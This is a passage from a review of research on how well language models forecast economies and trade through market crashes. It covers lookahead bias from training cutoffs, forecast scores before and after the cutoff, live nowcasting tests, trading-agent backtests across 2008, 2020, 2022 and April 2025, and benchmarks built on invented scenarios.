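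The numbers for May 2021 look similar, with growth of 0.4%, inflation of 4.2% and an interest rate of zero. This time the models forecast higher growth when given the real date, because they associated that date with a recovery from the Covid-19 shock. Qwen3's responses often mentioned the recovery only as information it was not allowed to use, but its growth forecasts were still higher.

In most of these cases, the model used information that the prompt had ruled out but that a real forecaster would have had at the time. A second version of the test let the model use everything known up to the forecast date, and the real and false dates still gave different forecasts. Eliseev and Seleznev call one possible cause context bias. A model has much more background knowledge about 2008 than about the months after its release, so a backtest may overstate how well it will forecast in future, even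 if nothing leaks from after the forecast date. Some later information did leak as well. In a forecast dated August 2008, when oil prices had only just begun to fall, Qwen3 cited their sharp drop in late 2008 and early 2009.

The forecasts under the false date are probably closer to what these models would produce if similar numbers appeared in a crisis they had not read about. Given the figures for November 2008, those forecasts warn of inflation when a deep recession is under way. But three statistics are very little to base a forecast on. An economist in November 2008 also knew that Lehman Brothers had failed, and a model with a search engine would find the equivalent news today.

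Eliseev and Seleznev also caution that a model might respond to the date itself, perhaps because some years appear often in science fiction. To check this, they set the cutoff close to the models' release and varied the future date up to 2035. Most of the differences were much smaller than those between real and false dates, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season and a few other cases were ambiguous. A model may also misread the task and treat the forecast date as the cutoff. The results apply only to one style of prompt and to models that do not reason at length before they answer. A model could also pass the test while using knowledge from after the cutoff, if it did so in both conditions.

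### Training a model that stops earlier

The most direct remedy is to build a model that has never read about the outcome. *DatedGPT* trains a series of models from scratch, each on about 100 billion word fragments from before a given year. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) goes further, with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a trillion word fragments. Its models come close in common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, two small models trained without a date limit.

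A model of this kind whose training data ended in 2006 could forecast the 2008 crisis without having read about it. However, it would be far weaker than the models people use now, so if it missed the crisis, the reason might be that it was too small. A larger version would be hard to build because there is less text from before 2006 to train on.

Lookahead bias does not always improve a model's backtest results. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) tests models trained on financial data ending in successive years by having them forecast US returns for earlier dates. Training on later data changed the forecasts considerably but generally made them less accurate. This is plausible if the model learns from the later data how markets behave in a different period, without remembering particular outcomes. So a researcher can't find a model's true skill by subtracting a fixed amount from its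 backtest results.

### Scores on either side of the cutoff

Another approach is to ask about events before and after the knowledge cutoff and compare the scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, did this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Every model's training data extended past the outcomes of 201 of the questions, and none extended as far as the outcomes of the other 276. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts,

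Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

The models averaged 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones. On the new questions, which covered events they could not have read about, they did barely better than answering 50% every time. Human forecasters on the site scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, counting only predictions made in the first two weeks of each question. This suggests that the two sets were about equally hard, and that the models' advantage on the old questions came mostly from memory.

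A further check used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on the same questions (lower is better). GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions that were new to both models, so DeepSeek's lead in that quarter is hard to explain by greater ability.

Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The paper presents the score of 0.11 as obtained under this instruction. But elsewhere it gives remaining gaps of 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models, so the full gap of 0.13 was more likely measured without the instruction. The remaining gap was larger for reasoning models even though 98.8% of their written explanations contained no visible use of forbidden knowledge. As with DeepSeek's account of November 2008, an explanation that follows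 the instruction is weak evidence that the forecast does too.

Estimating from past rates gives much less certainty than knowing the answer, as two questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash illustrate. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, it gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. Asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, it estimated the usual rate of signing and answered 67%. No country signed, but the method is sound, and a single miss at 67% does not count against it.

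*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) found almost no overall gap in performance between earlier and later events. The researchers gave four Claude models and two older Qwen models 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no other information and no search. About half of the questions had been settled by the end of 2024, and the rest after the middle of 2025. The Claude models did slightly better on the later, supposedly new events, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with between 0.196 and 0.220 on the earlier ones (lower is better).

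### Why the two comparisons disagree

Part of the answer is that the later Polymarket questions were easier. For a version of Claude Opus, Li, Li and Cong split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of outcomes and is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally common. From the earlier to the later questions, uncertainty fell from 0.233 to 0.215. This drop of 0.018 is larger than the score's total improvement of 0.014. Resolution also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034, so the model became worse at separating events that happened from those that did not, but its probabilities became better calibrated.

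The Qwen models provide another check on whether the two groups of questions differ in difficulty. Their training ended in October 2023, and the study treats both groups as new to them. Their scores improved by 0.021 and 0.030, about as much as the Claude models' did. If that improvement measures how much easier the questions became, crossing the cutoff worsened the Claude models' scores by less than 0.01 on average.

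Easier questions therefore hide only a small loss of accuracy, and most of the disagreement is in the scores on old events. The models scored 0.11 on old Metaculus questions, but the Claude models scored about 0.2 on old Polymarket ones, hardly better than someone who knew only how often the answer was "yes". They had apparently remembered few of those outcomes, so they had little advantage to lose on new events. In the later group, half of the questions were in a miscellaneous category, and many of the others were about sport, cryptocurrency prices or the weather. A model is unlikely to have retained, for example, the result of a minor match. Li, Wang and colleagues found the same contrast within their own questions, where the gap was 0.111 for geopolitics and only 0.010 for business.

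The two studies also used different models, and the later Polymarket questions were not new to every model in the Polymarket study. Those questions began at the end of June 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a training cutoff of January 2026, and about two-fifths of its later questions were settled before then. This overlap cannot fully explain why it showed no loss, because Claude Opus 4.1, with a cutoff of March 2025, showed none either.

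Performance also varied with prominence in the Polymarket data, where Li, Li and Cong measured a question's prominence by the amount of money bet on it. Before the cutoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the most heavily traded third of questions than on the least traded third, by 0.026. After the cutoff, it did worse on the most heavily traded third, by 0.019. All four Claude models and the larger Qwen model showed the same reversal. These are small differences between groups of a few hundred questions, and because the models answered the same questions, their agreement is weaker support than five separate results would be. Still, the reversal fits the evidence on memorisation. The 2008 crash is a very prominent event, so a backtest on it is likely to exaggerate a model's skill more than a test on obscure events would. However, only 14 of the post-cutoff questions were about finance, which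 is far too few to measure the effect there.

The models' errors also became more alike after the cutoff. The average correlation of squared errors between pairs of models rose from 0.42 to 0.62, and among the Claude models from 0.53 to 0.75. A bank that asks several models about a new event may therefore get less independent advice than their record on old events suggests. Some of this similarity is harmless. If every model gives a cautious answer near the usual frequency, an unusual outcome hurts all of their scores at once, even if none of them reasoned badly.

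### When a model misremembers a similar event

Accurate memory of past events should help a model predict similar new ones. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested this with four models from 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first asked the models about 1,300 settled Polymarket questions. A model scored 1 for recalling the right outcome with accurate supporting facts, 0.5 for the right outcome with factual errors, and 0 for the wrong outcome. They then asked for forecasts on questions that were still open, and matched each open question with the ten most similar settled ones.

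Forecasts were worse where the model had misremembered those similar events. With partly correct recall as the baseline, the coefficient on the share of wrong recollections was 0.20, so the expected loss rises by about 0.04 if two of the ten similar events move from "partly correct" to "wrong". The coefficient for events the model did not remember at all was only 0.07. This suggests that misremembering an earlier bank run could harm a forecast about the next one more than not remembering it at all.

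The study cannot establish that the false memories cause the bad forecasts, because a model may do badly at both recall and forecasting on topics that its training data barely covered. A more serious limitation for financial crises is that Bhaskara and colleagues scored forecasts on the open questions by their distance from the market price, since the outcomes were not yet known. A model that correctly predicted a crash that traders had missed would therefore get a bad score.

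### Live forecasts of the economy

Forecasts made before the figures exist avoid the problem of memorised outcomes. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests such forecasts for 16 US economic indicators. The task was nowcasting, which means estimating a figure for the current or just-completed period before its official release. Four models with web search, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, updated their estimates every hour for figures released between December 2025 and May 2026.

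The main comparison was with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists. The researchers gave more weight to indicators that usually move share prices. They used past data to convert each gap between an estimate and the consensus into a predicted share-price reaction, then calculated

score = (E_c − E_m) / (E_c + E_m),

where E_m is the total squared error of the reactions predicted from the model's estimates, and E_c is the total for the consensus. Zero is a tie and a positive score favours the model. GPT-5 scored +0.004, and the other three models were somewhat below zero. Three indicators, consumer prices, retail sales and a second measure of consumer inflation, accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

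Matching professional economists is a good result, and memory of the outcomes cannot explain it. But a nowcast has a horizon of only a few weeks and covers a period that is mostly or entirely over. Nowcasting tests whether a model can gather and combine current evidence, and a model could do that very well without being able to foresee a recession a year away.

The closest thing to a surprise in that period was inflation in March 2026. GPT-5's estimate stayed near 2.7% until 8 April, then jumped to about 3% within a few hours and stayed close to the figure published two days later. On the day of the jump, an official report showed an unexpectedly large fall in petrol stocks, and the central bank published minutes warning of higher inflation. The researchers inferred the connection between this news and the jump from the timing and a rough calculation of the effect of petrol prices. If they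 are right, the model reacted quickly to a familiar kind of news but did not anticipate the change.

A follow-up in July and August 2026 covered a calm period. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured each surprise, the gap between the official figure and the consensus, in units of its usual historical size. The actual surprises averaged 0.62. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone predicted surprises averaging 0.97, got the direction right 38% of the time, and scored −0.080. A team of agents built on the same model, with one researching and another verifying, predicted surprises averaging 0.26, got the direction right 54% of the time, and scored +0.020.

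A simple calculation shows why caution pays in such a period. If a forecast departs from the consensus by a, the true surprise has size s, and the direction is right with probability h, the expected squared error changes by

a² − 2as(2h − 1).

With s = 0.62 and h = 0.54, a forecast improves on the consensus only if a is below about 0.10. The team's average departure of 0.26 is above that limit, so its positive score must come from doing well on larger or more heavily weighted surprises, or from luck. If the surprise were five times its usual size, the best departure at the same hit rate would be 0.4, and a team that predicted 0.26 would still miss by 4.74 even if it got the direction right. A method chosen for doing well in a quiet summer could be nearly useless in a large shock.

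### A preference for the status quo

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on how individual American households behave. In 32 tasks covering spending, income, work, housing and expectations, the models received a household's history and current economic conditions and predicted what the household would report next. Their performance did not drop on data released after 16 February 2026, which is later than most of the models' cutoffs. This is encouraging, but a model is much less likely to have memorised one family's survey answers than the path of GDP, so the models had less memorised data to rely on even before that date. XGBoost, an older statistical method trained separately for each task, still ranked first, narrowly ahead of Fable 5.1.

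The models' errors are more relevant to crises than their ranking. In one task the models had to predict whether unemployed people would still be unemployed a month later. Only half were, but three leading models predicted that 94% to 100% would be, and missed every person who stopped looking for work. Choosing the most common outcome for each person is a reasonable way to maximise the number of correct answers, but across 1,000 people it implies that between 0 and 60 leave unemployment in a month, when about 500 do. An economic simulation based on these answers would show far too little movement in the labour market.

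The models can also err in the other direction, by predicting too large a response. When a survey asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income people would spend or donate, the median household answered 5%, while the leading models predicted 30% to 40%. Making all the predicted changes larger would therefore not correct the models. Huang and colleagues included real policy changes, such as the US tax payments of 2008, and Fable 5.1's error on numerical tasks of this type was 13.6% lower than the error from assuming no response. But the prompts for these tasks describe the shock, so the model has to predict only how a household responds to it.

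### Turning points are missing from the live record

The live tests have so far not covered a financial crisis on the scale of 2008 or a shock like that of March 2020. This is to be expected, because if a recession begins about once every ten years, a six-month test has roughly a 5% chance of catching the start of one. Running more models, or asking them every hour, produces many more forecasts but doesn't raise that chance. The results are therefore good evidence only about how models forecast new dates in fairly ordinary conditions.

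*Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) tries to recover some information from a past turning point, the rise in inflation in 2021 that most forecasters missed. Its experiment gives the same language model different personas with different historical experience, then compares their forecasts. If knowledge of what happened after 2021 adds the same amount L to every forecast, it cancels out:

(f₁ + L) − (f₂ + L) = f₁ − f₂.

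This design can show whether experience of earlier inflation changes the forecast, but not how accurate the model would have been in 2021, because the level of each forecast still contains L. The assumption of an equal effect may also be wrong. Many writers compared the 1970s with 2021, so a persona who remembers the 1970s may prompt the model to draw more heavily on what it has read about 2021.

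Zhao, Zhang and colleagues are keeping their live test running. If it is still running when the next downturn starts, it will provide an hourly record of the models' forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome.

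## Trading results in crashes and after the knowledge cutoff

No crash has occurred yet during the live forecasting tests, but several trading tests have included one. Researchers have run trading agents on market data from 2008, 2020 and 2022, and one group had nine models trading on live prices when the United States announced heavy tariffs in April 2025. Trading also tests how much a model sells after predicting a fall and when it buys back, which a forecast score does not measure.

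If an agent earns less after its model's knowledge cutoff, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may no longer have memories of the outcome to draw on, the period may have been harder for every investor, or the model may have coped badly with unfamiliar conditions. Roughly,

change in return = lost memory + harder period + failure on new conditions + luck.

Only the third term is evidence about unprecedented events, and a simple before-and-after comparison measures only the total.

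### Returns on either side of the cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, re-ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021 and in the second half of 2024. The market rose by 13.79% in the first period and 13.35% in the second, so its overall direction cannot explain a large difference in the agents' results.

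All five agents earned total returns 50% to 72% lower in 2024 than in 2021. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return above the interest rate on cash by the volatility of returns, fell by 51% to 62%.

An agent whose return fell by half, from 60% to 30%, would still have beaten the market comfortably both times. The paper describes the later returns as a statistical zero, but in its own results for July 2024 to June 2025, three multi-agent systems, also running on GPT-4o, beat buying and holding on all six assets tested. Results from six chosen assets over one year are weak evidence of skill, but they are hard to reconcile with a complete collapse in returns.

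In *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026), agents traded five large technology shares over similar periods, April to September 2021 and July to December 2024. Buying and holding the five returned 25.3% in the first period and 24.8% in the second. Alongside three ordinary models, the paper tested a better control, Pitinf, a commercial family of models with a cutoff of January 2020, for which both periods were new.

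| Return minus buy-and-hold (percentage points) | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Momentum rule (buys recent winners) | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random portfolio | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The Pitinf models did slightly better in 2024, which suggests that the other models declined because they could no longer rely on memory. If the year had been harder for language models in general, the Pitinf models should have done worse too. The size of the effect depends on the control. DeepSeek's result worsened by 23 points relative to Pitinf-Large, but by only 11 relative to the random portfolio. Neither control is ideal, because the Pitinf models may differ from DeepSeek in more than their cutoff,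 and the random portfolio also bet against shares.

The test is also small, with five shares and six monthly decisions in each period. DeepSeek's stated cutoff of July 2024 falls at the start of the second period. Benhenda argues that memorization hurts larger ordinary models more, but the larger Llama model declined less than the smaller one and did better in 2024, so the claim depends on comparing DeepSeek with a different family of models. The market rose in both periods, so the results provide little evidence about crashes.

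A control is needed even when the two periods look alike. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that four leading models failed the usual before-and-after check on questions that had all been settled after their cutoffs, so memory could not have been the reason. A model legitimately has more information about the world close to its cutoff, and this can produce the same decline in scores. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of passive backtesting can separate leaked outcomes, this recency effect and real skill. A known cutoff date can reveal leakage at the boundary, and a matched control without leakage can measure it across the whole period. At the boundaries they tested, they found no significant leakage in five models that had appeared to get worse after the cutoff.

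Under one model of leakage, it is concentrated in outcomes that surprised forecasters and that the training data covered well. Most famous crashes fit both conditions.

### Changing the data and keeping the moment

Li, Zeng and colleagues roughly reversed the fake date tests on economic forecasts, which kept the statistics and changed the date. They altered what the agents saw at 30 important moments for each of ten large US companies between January 2022 and June 2023. They changed or removed events such as earnings reports, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and altered technical indicators and company ratios, such as the share price relative to earnings. An agent that follows its inputs should often change its decision when the earnings report disappears and the price history becomes random.

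The main measure was the share of decisions that stayed the same. It ranged from 69% for TradingAgents, which simulates the staff of a trading firm, to 82% for FinMem, which stores summaries of past events. Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly reciting what they had memorised.

That conclusion is stronger than the measure allows. Suppose an agent has no memory of the period, ignores its inputs, and chooses "buy" 90% of the time and "sell" and "hold" 5% each. Two independent decisions by this agent would agree with probability

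0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 81.5%,

almost exactly FinMem's score. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would help to tell the two apart, because a general tendency to buy would remain and memories of the outcome would not.

Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence, because the researchers chose what the models would memorise. They further trained two small models on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on the familiar data rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55% to 77% for Llama-3.1-8B, but accuracy on unseen data fell by 22% and 18% respectively, relative to its earlier level. Memorising outcomes may therefore make a model worse at new cases, although training a small model on one narrow dataset gives it much heavier exposure to that data than ordinary training would.

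Their proposed remedy, FactFin, has the language model write a trading program instead of making each decision. One component turns current news and market data into numerical inputs, and a search procedure tries many variations of the program. A simulator then runs each version on real and altered data and favours programs with a low value of

α × (unchanged decisions) + β × (stability of confidence) − γ × (response to inputs),

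where α, β and γ are weights. From July 2024 to June 2025, FactFin returned 36.7% on Apple, while holding the share lost 3.4%. On Tesla it returned 165%, against 58% for holding.

The reported returns cover the whole year, so they do not show how the program behaved during the tariff shock in April. The simulator supplied only part of the gain, since FactFin without it still earned 28.1% on Apple. A program that picked "buy", "sell" or "hold" at random would leave 33% of its decisions unchanged, so the low share reported, between 24% and 34%, is less impressive than it looks.

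Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, estimate how familiar a model is with each outcome. They give it only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and ask whether the share rose or fell, with "unknown" as a third option. The familiarity score is the total probability the model assigns to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day its shares soared after news of a government loan, Llama-3.3-70B assigned 99.99% to "up" without seeing any news. The model's forecasts from headlines were more accurate where this score was high. A rise of one standard deviation in familiarity strengthened the link between forecast and next-day return by about a third. The extra accuracy was no longer detectable after the cutoff, as one would expect if it came from memory, though the scores there are so close to zero that they leave little variation to test.

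### Rising and falling markets since 2004

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built FINSABER, a backtest that covers 2004 to 2024, long enough to show how agents behave in several kinds of market. It picks shares from the historical membership of the S&P 500, including companies that later disappeared, so the results do not depend only on firms that survived.

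FinMem's original evaluation reported a 61.8% return on Tesla over about six months of 2022 and 2023. In a later test over the same dates, it earned 5.3% with GPT-4o and 19.9% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Over a longer period, with five randomly selected shares at a time, FinMem lost 0.1% a year, while another agent, FinAgent, gained 4.5% a year and buying and holding gained 6.7%.

Li, Kim and colleagues then classified calendar years as bull years if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, bear years if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. In bull years, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.61 for buying and holding, 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In bear years, the figures were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97. They conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

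The poor results in bull years are convincing, but those in bear years are harder to interpret. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned −18.6% in 2022 and +17.2% in 2020. Both years would count as sideways on those figures, even though the market lost a third of its value in 23 trading days in 2020. The bear-market scores therefore depend largely on 2008. The Sharpe ratio also does not show how much money an agent lost. Keeping half of a portfolio in cash halves both its excess return and its volatility, so the loss relative to cash halves but the ratio stays the same.

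GPT-4o's training data probably covered most of these two decades, and Li, Kim and colleagues did not correct for that, but the agents evidently did not profit from anything the model had memorized.

### Selling near the bottom in 2020

Wang's benchmark covers the crash year itself. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded 56 large US shares in 2020, in 2022 and from January to 11 November 2026. They made decisions after every fifth trading day and could see each headline only after its actual publication time. In "blind" runs, Wang replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers.

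In the blind runs, the agents held on average 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February 2020. At the low on 23 March they held 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the recovery, only 42%. Much of this reduction came too late and lasted too long.

Buying back late can miss most of a recovery. After a fall of 33.7%, the market has to rise by 51% to regain its peak. If a portfolio holds 14% in stocks at the low and buys no more, it gains only about 7% from that rise. Over 2020, GPT-5.6 Luna returned 0.9%, Gemini 13.7% and Sonnet 25.4%, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund. Holding all 56 stocks in equal amounts would have returned 40.1%, but that figure is inflated because Wang chose companies that are among the largest today.

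The same caution helped in 2022, when the market fell more slowly and did not recover within the year. The S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%, while the models' average results ranged from a loss of 8.4% to a gain of 1.4%. To see whether this was skill, Wang estimated each agent's beta (how much its portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%) and its exposure to smaller companies, growth shares and recent winners. Alpha is the return that these exposures don't explain. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The average is better evidence than any single run, which could detect only an alpha of roughly 14% a year or more.

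Reading the news did not reduce the agents' losses in the crash. In six matched pairs of runs with two models, agents with headlines lost 16.6% between the peak and the low, and agents without them lost 15.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Wang also tested whether the models used their memories. With no data in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the moves of individual shares in 2022 quite accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between its guesses and the actual moves. For moves after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25. Yet it did not trade as if it remembered what came next when it saw real names and dates. Seeing them raised its average return in the individual runs from 0.9% to 14.4% in 2020, but increased its average loss from 3.7% to 9.7% in 2022. Its beta roughly doubled in both years. A model acting on its memory of 2022 should have held fewer shares, so the names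 and dates seem to have made it more willing to invest in general.

These results differ from those in *Profit Mirage*, and differences in set-up could explain why. Wang used newer models, simpler agents without tools or long memory, and strict timing of the news. Wrong timing alone can create false profits, because it lets future information into a backtest even if the model remembers nothing. A simple rule that buys after good company news and bets against a share after bad news earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, which let it trade on evening news at that afternoon's price. With correct timing, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

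### Live trading through the tariff shock of 2025

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Travel is Cheating*, avoided both problems by trading on live data. Their system, DeepFund, gave nine models $100,000 each in simulated money from 17 March to 17 April 2025. The models traded shares in Apple, American Express, Bank of America, Coca-Cola and Chevron every day. Between 2 and 9 April, the US government announced heavy tariffs on imports and then paused them.

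Only Grok 3 mini made money, but seven of the nine models did better than the S&P 500, which lost 6.9% over the same month. The paper nevertheless treats the other eight models' losses as a sign of how limited the models are. The table compares each model's return with what its beta alone would have produced (beta × −6.91%).

| Model | Return | Beta | Return from beta alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
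| Grok 3 mini | +1.1% | 0.42 | −2.9% | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.9% | 0.35 | −2.4% | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −3.7% | 0.64 | −4.4% | +0.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −4.3% | 0.36 | −2.5% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.7% | 0.94 | −6.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | −5.9% | 0.77 | −5.3% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | −6.7% | 0.48 | −3.3% | −3.4 |
| GLM-4-Air | −7.5% | 0.78 | −5.4% | −2.1 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | −8.1% | 0.84 | −5.8% | −2.3 |

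After this adjustment, four models come out ahead and five behind, with an average difference of about −0.5 points. Much of the models' apparent resilience therefore came from holding cash. Grok kept about 60% of its money in cash at the start, while DeepSeek invested nearly 90%. DeepSeek's portfolio fell as much as 14.5% from its peak, compared with 5.5% for Grok and 13.7% for the index.

Grok's four-point lead is harder to attribute to caution, but it may be luck. Of its 21 Apple trades, 12 came before a price move in the right direction, compared with 6 of 11 for DeepSeek. Both models turned pessimistic after the government announced the tariffs, and both struggled to anticipate the rebound on 9 April, when Apple rose from $172 to $199. Few people outside the government could have known that a pause was coming, so missing it matters less than how much stock an agent still holds when such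 a reversal comes.

One month of trading in five shares is too little to rank the models, which are now well over a year old. It does show that a language model can trade through a sudden shock whose outcome was not in its training data and lose about as much as its exposure implies. The shock was unusually large, but its mechanism was mostly familiar, because the training data included plenty of text showing that import taxes raise costs and that governments sometimes reverse them.

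### Instructions that set how much an agent holds

Since exposure to stocks explains so much of these results, an agent's instructions may matter as much as the model. Wang tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna on a smaller list of nine shares and index funds. One version of the prompt told the model to keep at least 30% in cash when market conditions were uncertain or unfavourable. That sentence reduced the share of money in stocks by 30 percentage points and the portfolio's largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points.

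The effect on returns depended on the kind of crash. A set of four risk rules, including this one, improved the return by 12.6 points in 2022 but worsened it by 25.5 points in 2020, when prices recovered quickly. An instruction to hold 30% in cash at all times had almost the same effect, improving the return by 11.9 points in 2022 and worsening it by 21.4 points in 2020. The four rules therefore added little beyond the effect of holding fewer shares.

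Allowing the agents to bet against shares had a similar effect. In tests with three models, it raised returns by 9.0 points in 2022 but lowered them by 14.4 points in 2020, because that year the agents placed the bets after the crash. When Wang let the agents borrow enough to hold positions worth twice their capital, none did. This is reassuring about these models under this prompt, though a firm could ask them to take more risk.

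These instructions did not make the agents better at recognising which kind of fall they were in. Someone who writes a cash rule after studying 2022 is assuming that the next fall will also be slow, so the most important forecast is made by the prompt writer rather than the agent.

### Isolating a failure on new conditions

A model with an early cutoff, such as Pitinf, can isolate lost memory, because neither period is familiar to it. Passive portfolios and simple trading rules show how hard a period was, provided they carry about as much market risk as the agent. To isolate a failure on new conditions, a researcher needs two periods that both fall after the cutoff, one ordinary and one highly unusual. If A is the agent's return and C is the return on a passive portfolio with the same exposure, the quantity of interest is

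(A_unusual − C_unusual) − (A_ordinary − C_ordinary).

If an agent beats its control by 1 point in ordinary months and trails it by 4 points in a shock, its novelty effect is −5 points. Memory cannot explain this drop, and comparing the agent with the control removes the loss that any similar portfolio would have suffered.

DeepFund covers the shock but no ordinary period for the same models. Wang's 2026 data include a sell-off in March and calmer months around it, and the whole period is new to some of the models, but the S&P 500 fund never fell more than 8.9% from its peak. *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark for trading options, covers all of 2025, which its designers chose partly for its regime shifts and periods of high volatility. For models with a cutoff before 2025, that year includes both shocks and ordinary periods they haven't seen.

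Random variation also makes a novelty effect hard to detect. In Wang's tests, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. If shorter periods were equally noisy, detecting a novelty effect of 5 points would take about seven runs in each period. Seven runs are easy to do, but they would all cover the April 2025 crash, so they would show only how reliably a model fails in that crash. Finding out whether novelty was the reason would require testing other crashes.

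## Tests built on invented and unfamiliar scenarios

Few real crashes happen after a model's training cutoff, so some researchers invent scenarios. This lets them choose what is new about each scenario and produce as many as they like. But an invented crisis has no real outcome, so they need something else to score the model against. They can use published research findings, the known rules of a simulated market, another language model's opinion, or a formula for portfolio losses. How much they can learn from a test depends largely on how good this substitute is.

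### When a known effect changes sign

In economics, the same cause can have opposite effects in different settings, as with the reversal in bonds in 2022. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can tell when this happens. The researchers started with working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and extracted causal claims, and the researchers kept those it found at least twice. Three other models then scored the claims for quality, and the researchers dropped the weakest 27%.

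That left 10,490 claims from 2,595 papers. Each claim consists of a cause, an outcome, a short description of the setting and the direction of the effect, which can be positive, negative, not significant or mixed. Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the study, checked a sample of 206 claims and judged the direction correct or mostly correct in 98% of them.

The main test uses 415 pairs of studies about the same or a similar cause and outcome. The model reads the first study's finding and the second study's setting, then predicts what the second study found. In one pair, the first study used US data from 1955 to 2014 and found that higher government spending raised output. The second covered US government spending and stimulus cheques, mostly between 1981 and 2008, and GPT-5.2 predicted that spending would raise output in this setting too.

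In another version of the test, the researchers reversed the first study's finding, so that spending appeared to reduce output. GPT-5.2 kept its prediction, but it also offered an explanation for the false finding.

The two findings agree in 291 of the 415 pairs, so a model that copies the first answer scores 70%. The other 124 pairs are more informative because copying gives the wrong answer.

| Average accuracy of 19 models | Findings agree | Findings differ |
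|---|---|---|
| Setting of the second study only | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| With a finding from an unrelated study | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| With the finding from the related study | 87.7% | 44.3% |

The related finding raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points when it carried over to the new setting, and lowered it by 11.5 points when it did not. An unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both groups, so the extra text explains only part of the 11.5-point loss. In the 50 pairs where the effect flipped between positive and negative, the related finding lowered accuracy by 17.3 points.

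This matters to anyone who gives a model a historical precedent when asking about a crisis. If q is the probability that the precedent misleads, the expected change in accuracy is

4.4 × (1 − q) − 11.5 × q,

which is positive only when q is below about 28%. Many precedents would meet that condition in ordinary times, but fewer would in the early months of a regime change.

More reasoning did not reliably help. Accuracy with falsified findings fell by 9.7 points on average when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 models from low to high and switched on extended thinking in Claude Haiku.

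Not all models have this weakness, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on the pairs with different findings, compared with an average of 44.3%. Three economists answered ten of the paired questions each and got 47% right where the findings differed, while the commercial models averaged 36% on the same questions. The sample is very small, but it gives no reason to think economists would find the task easy.

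### Findings published after the cutoff

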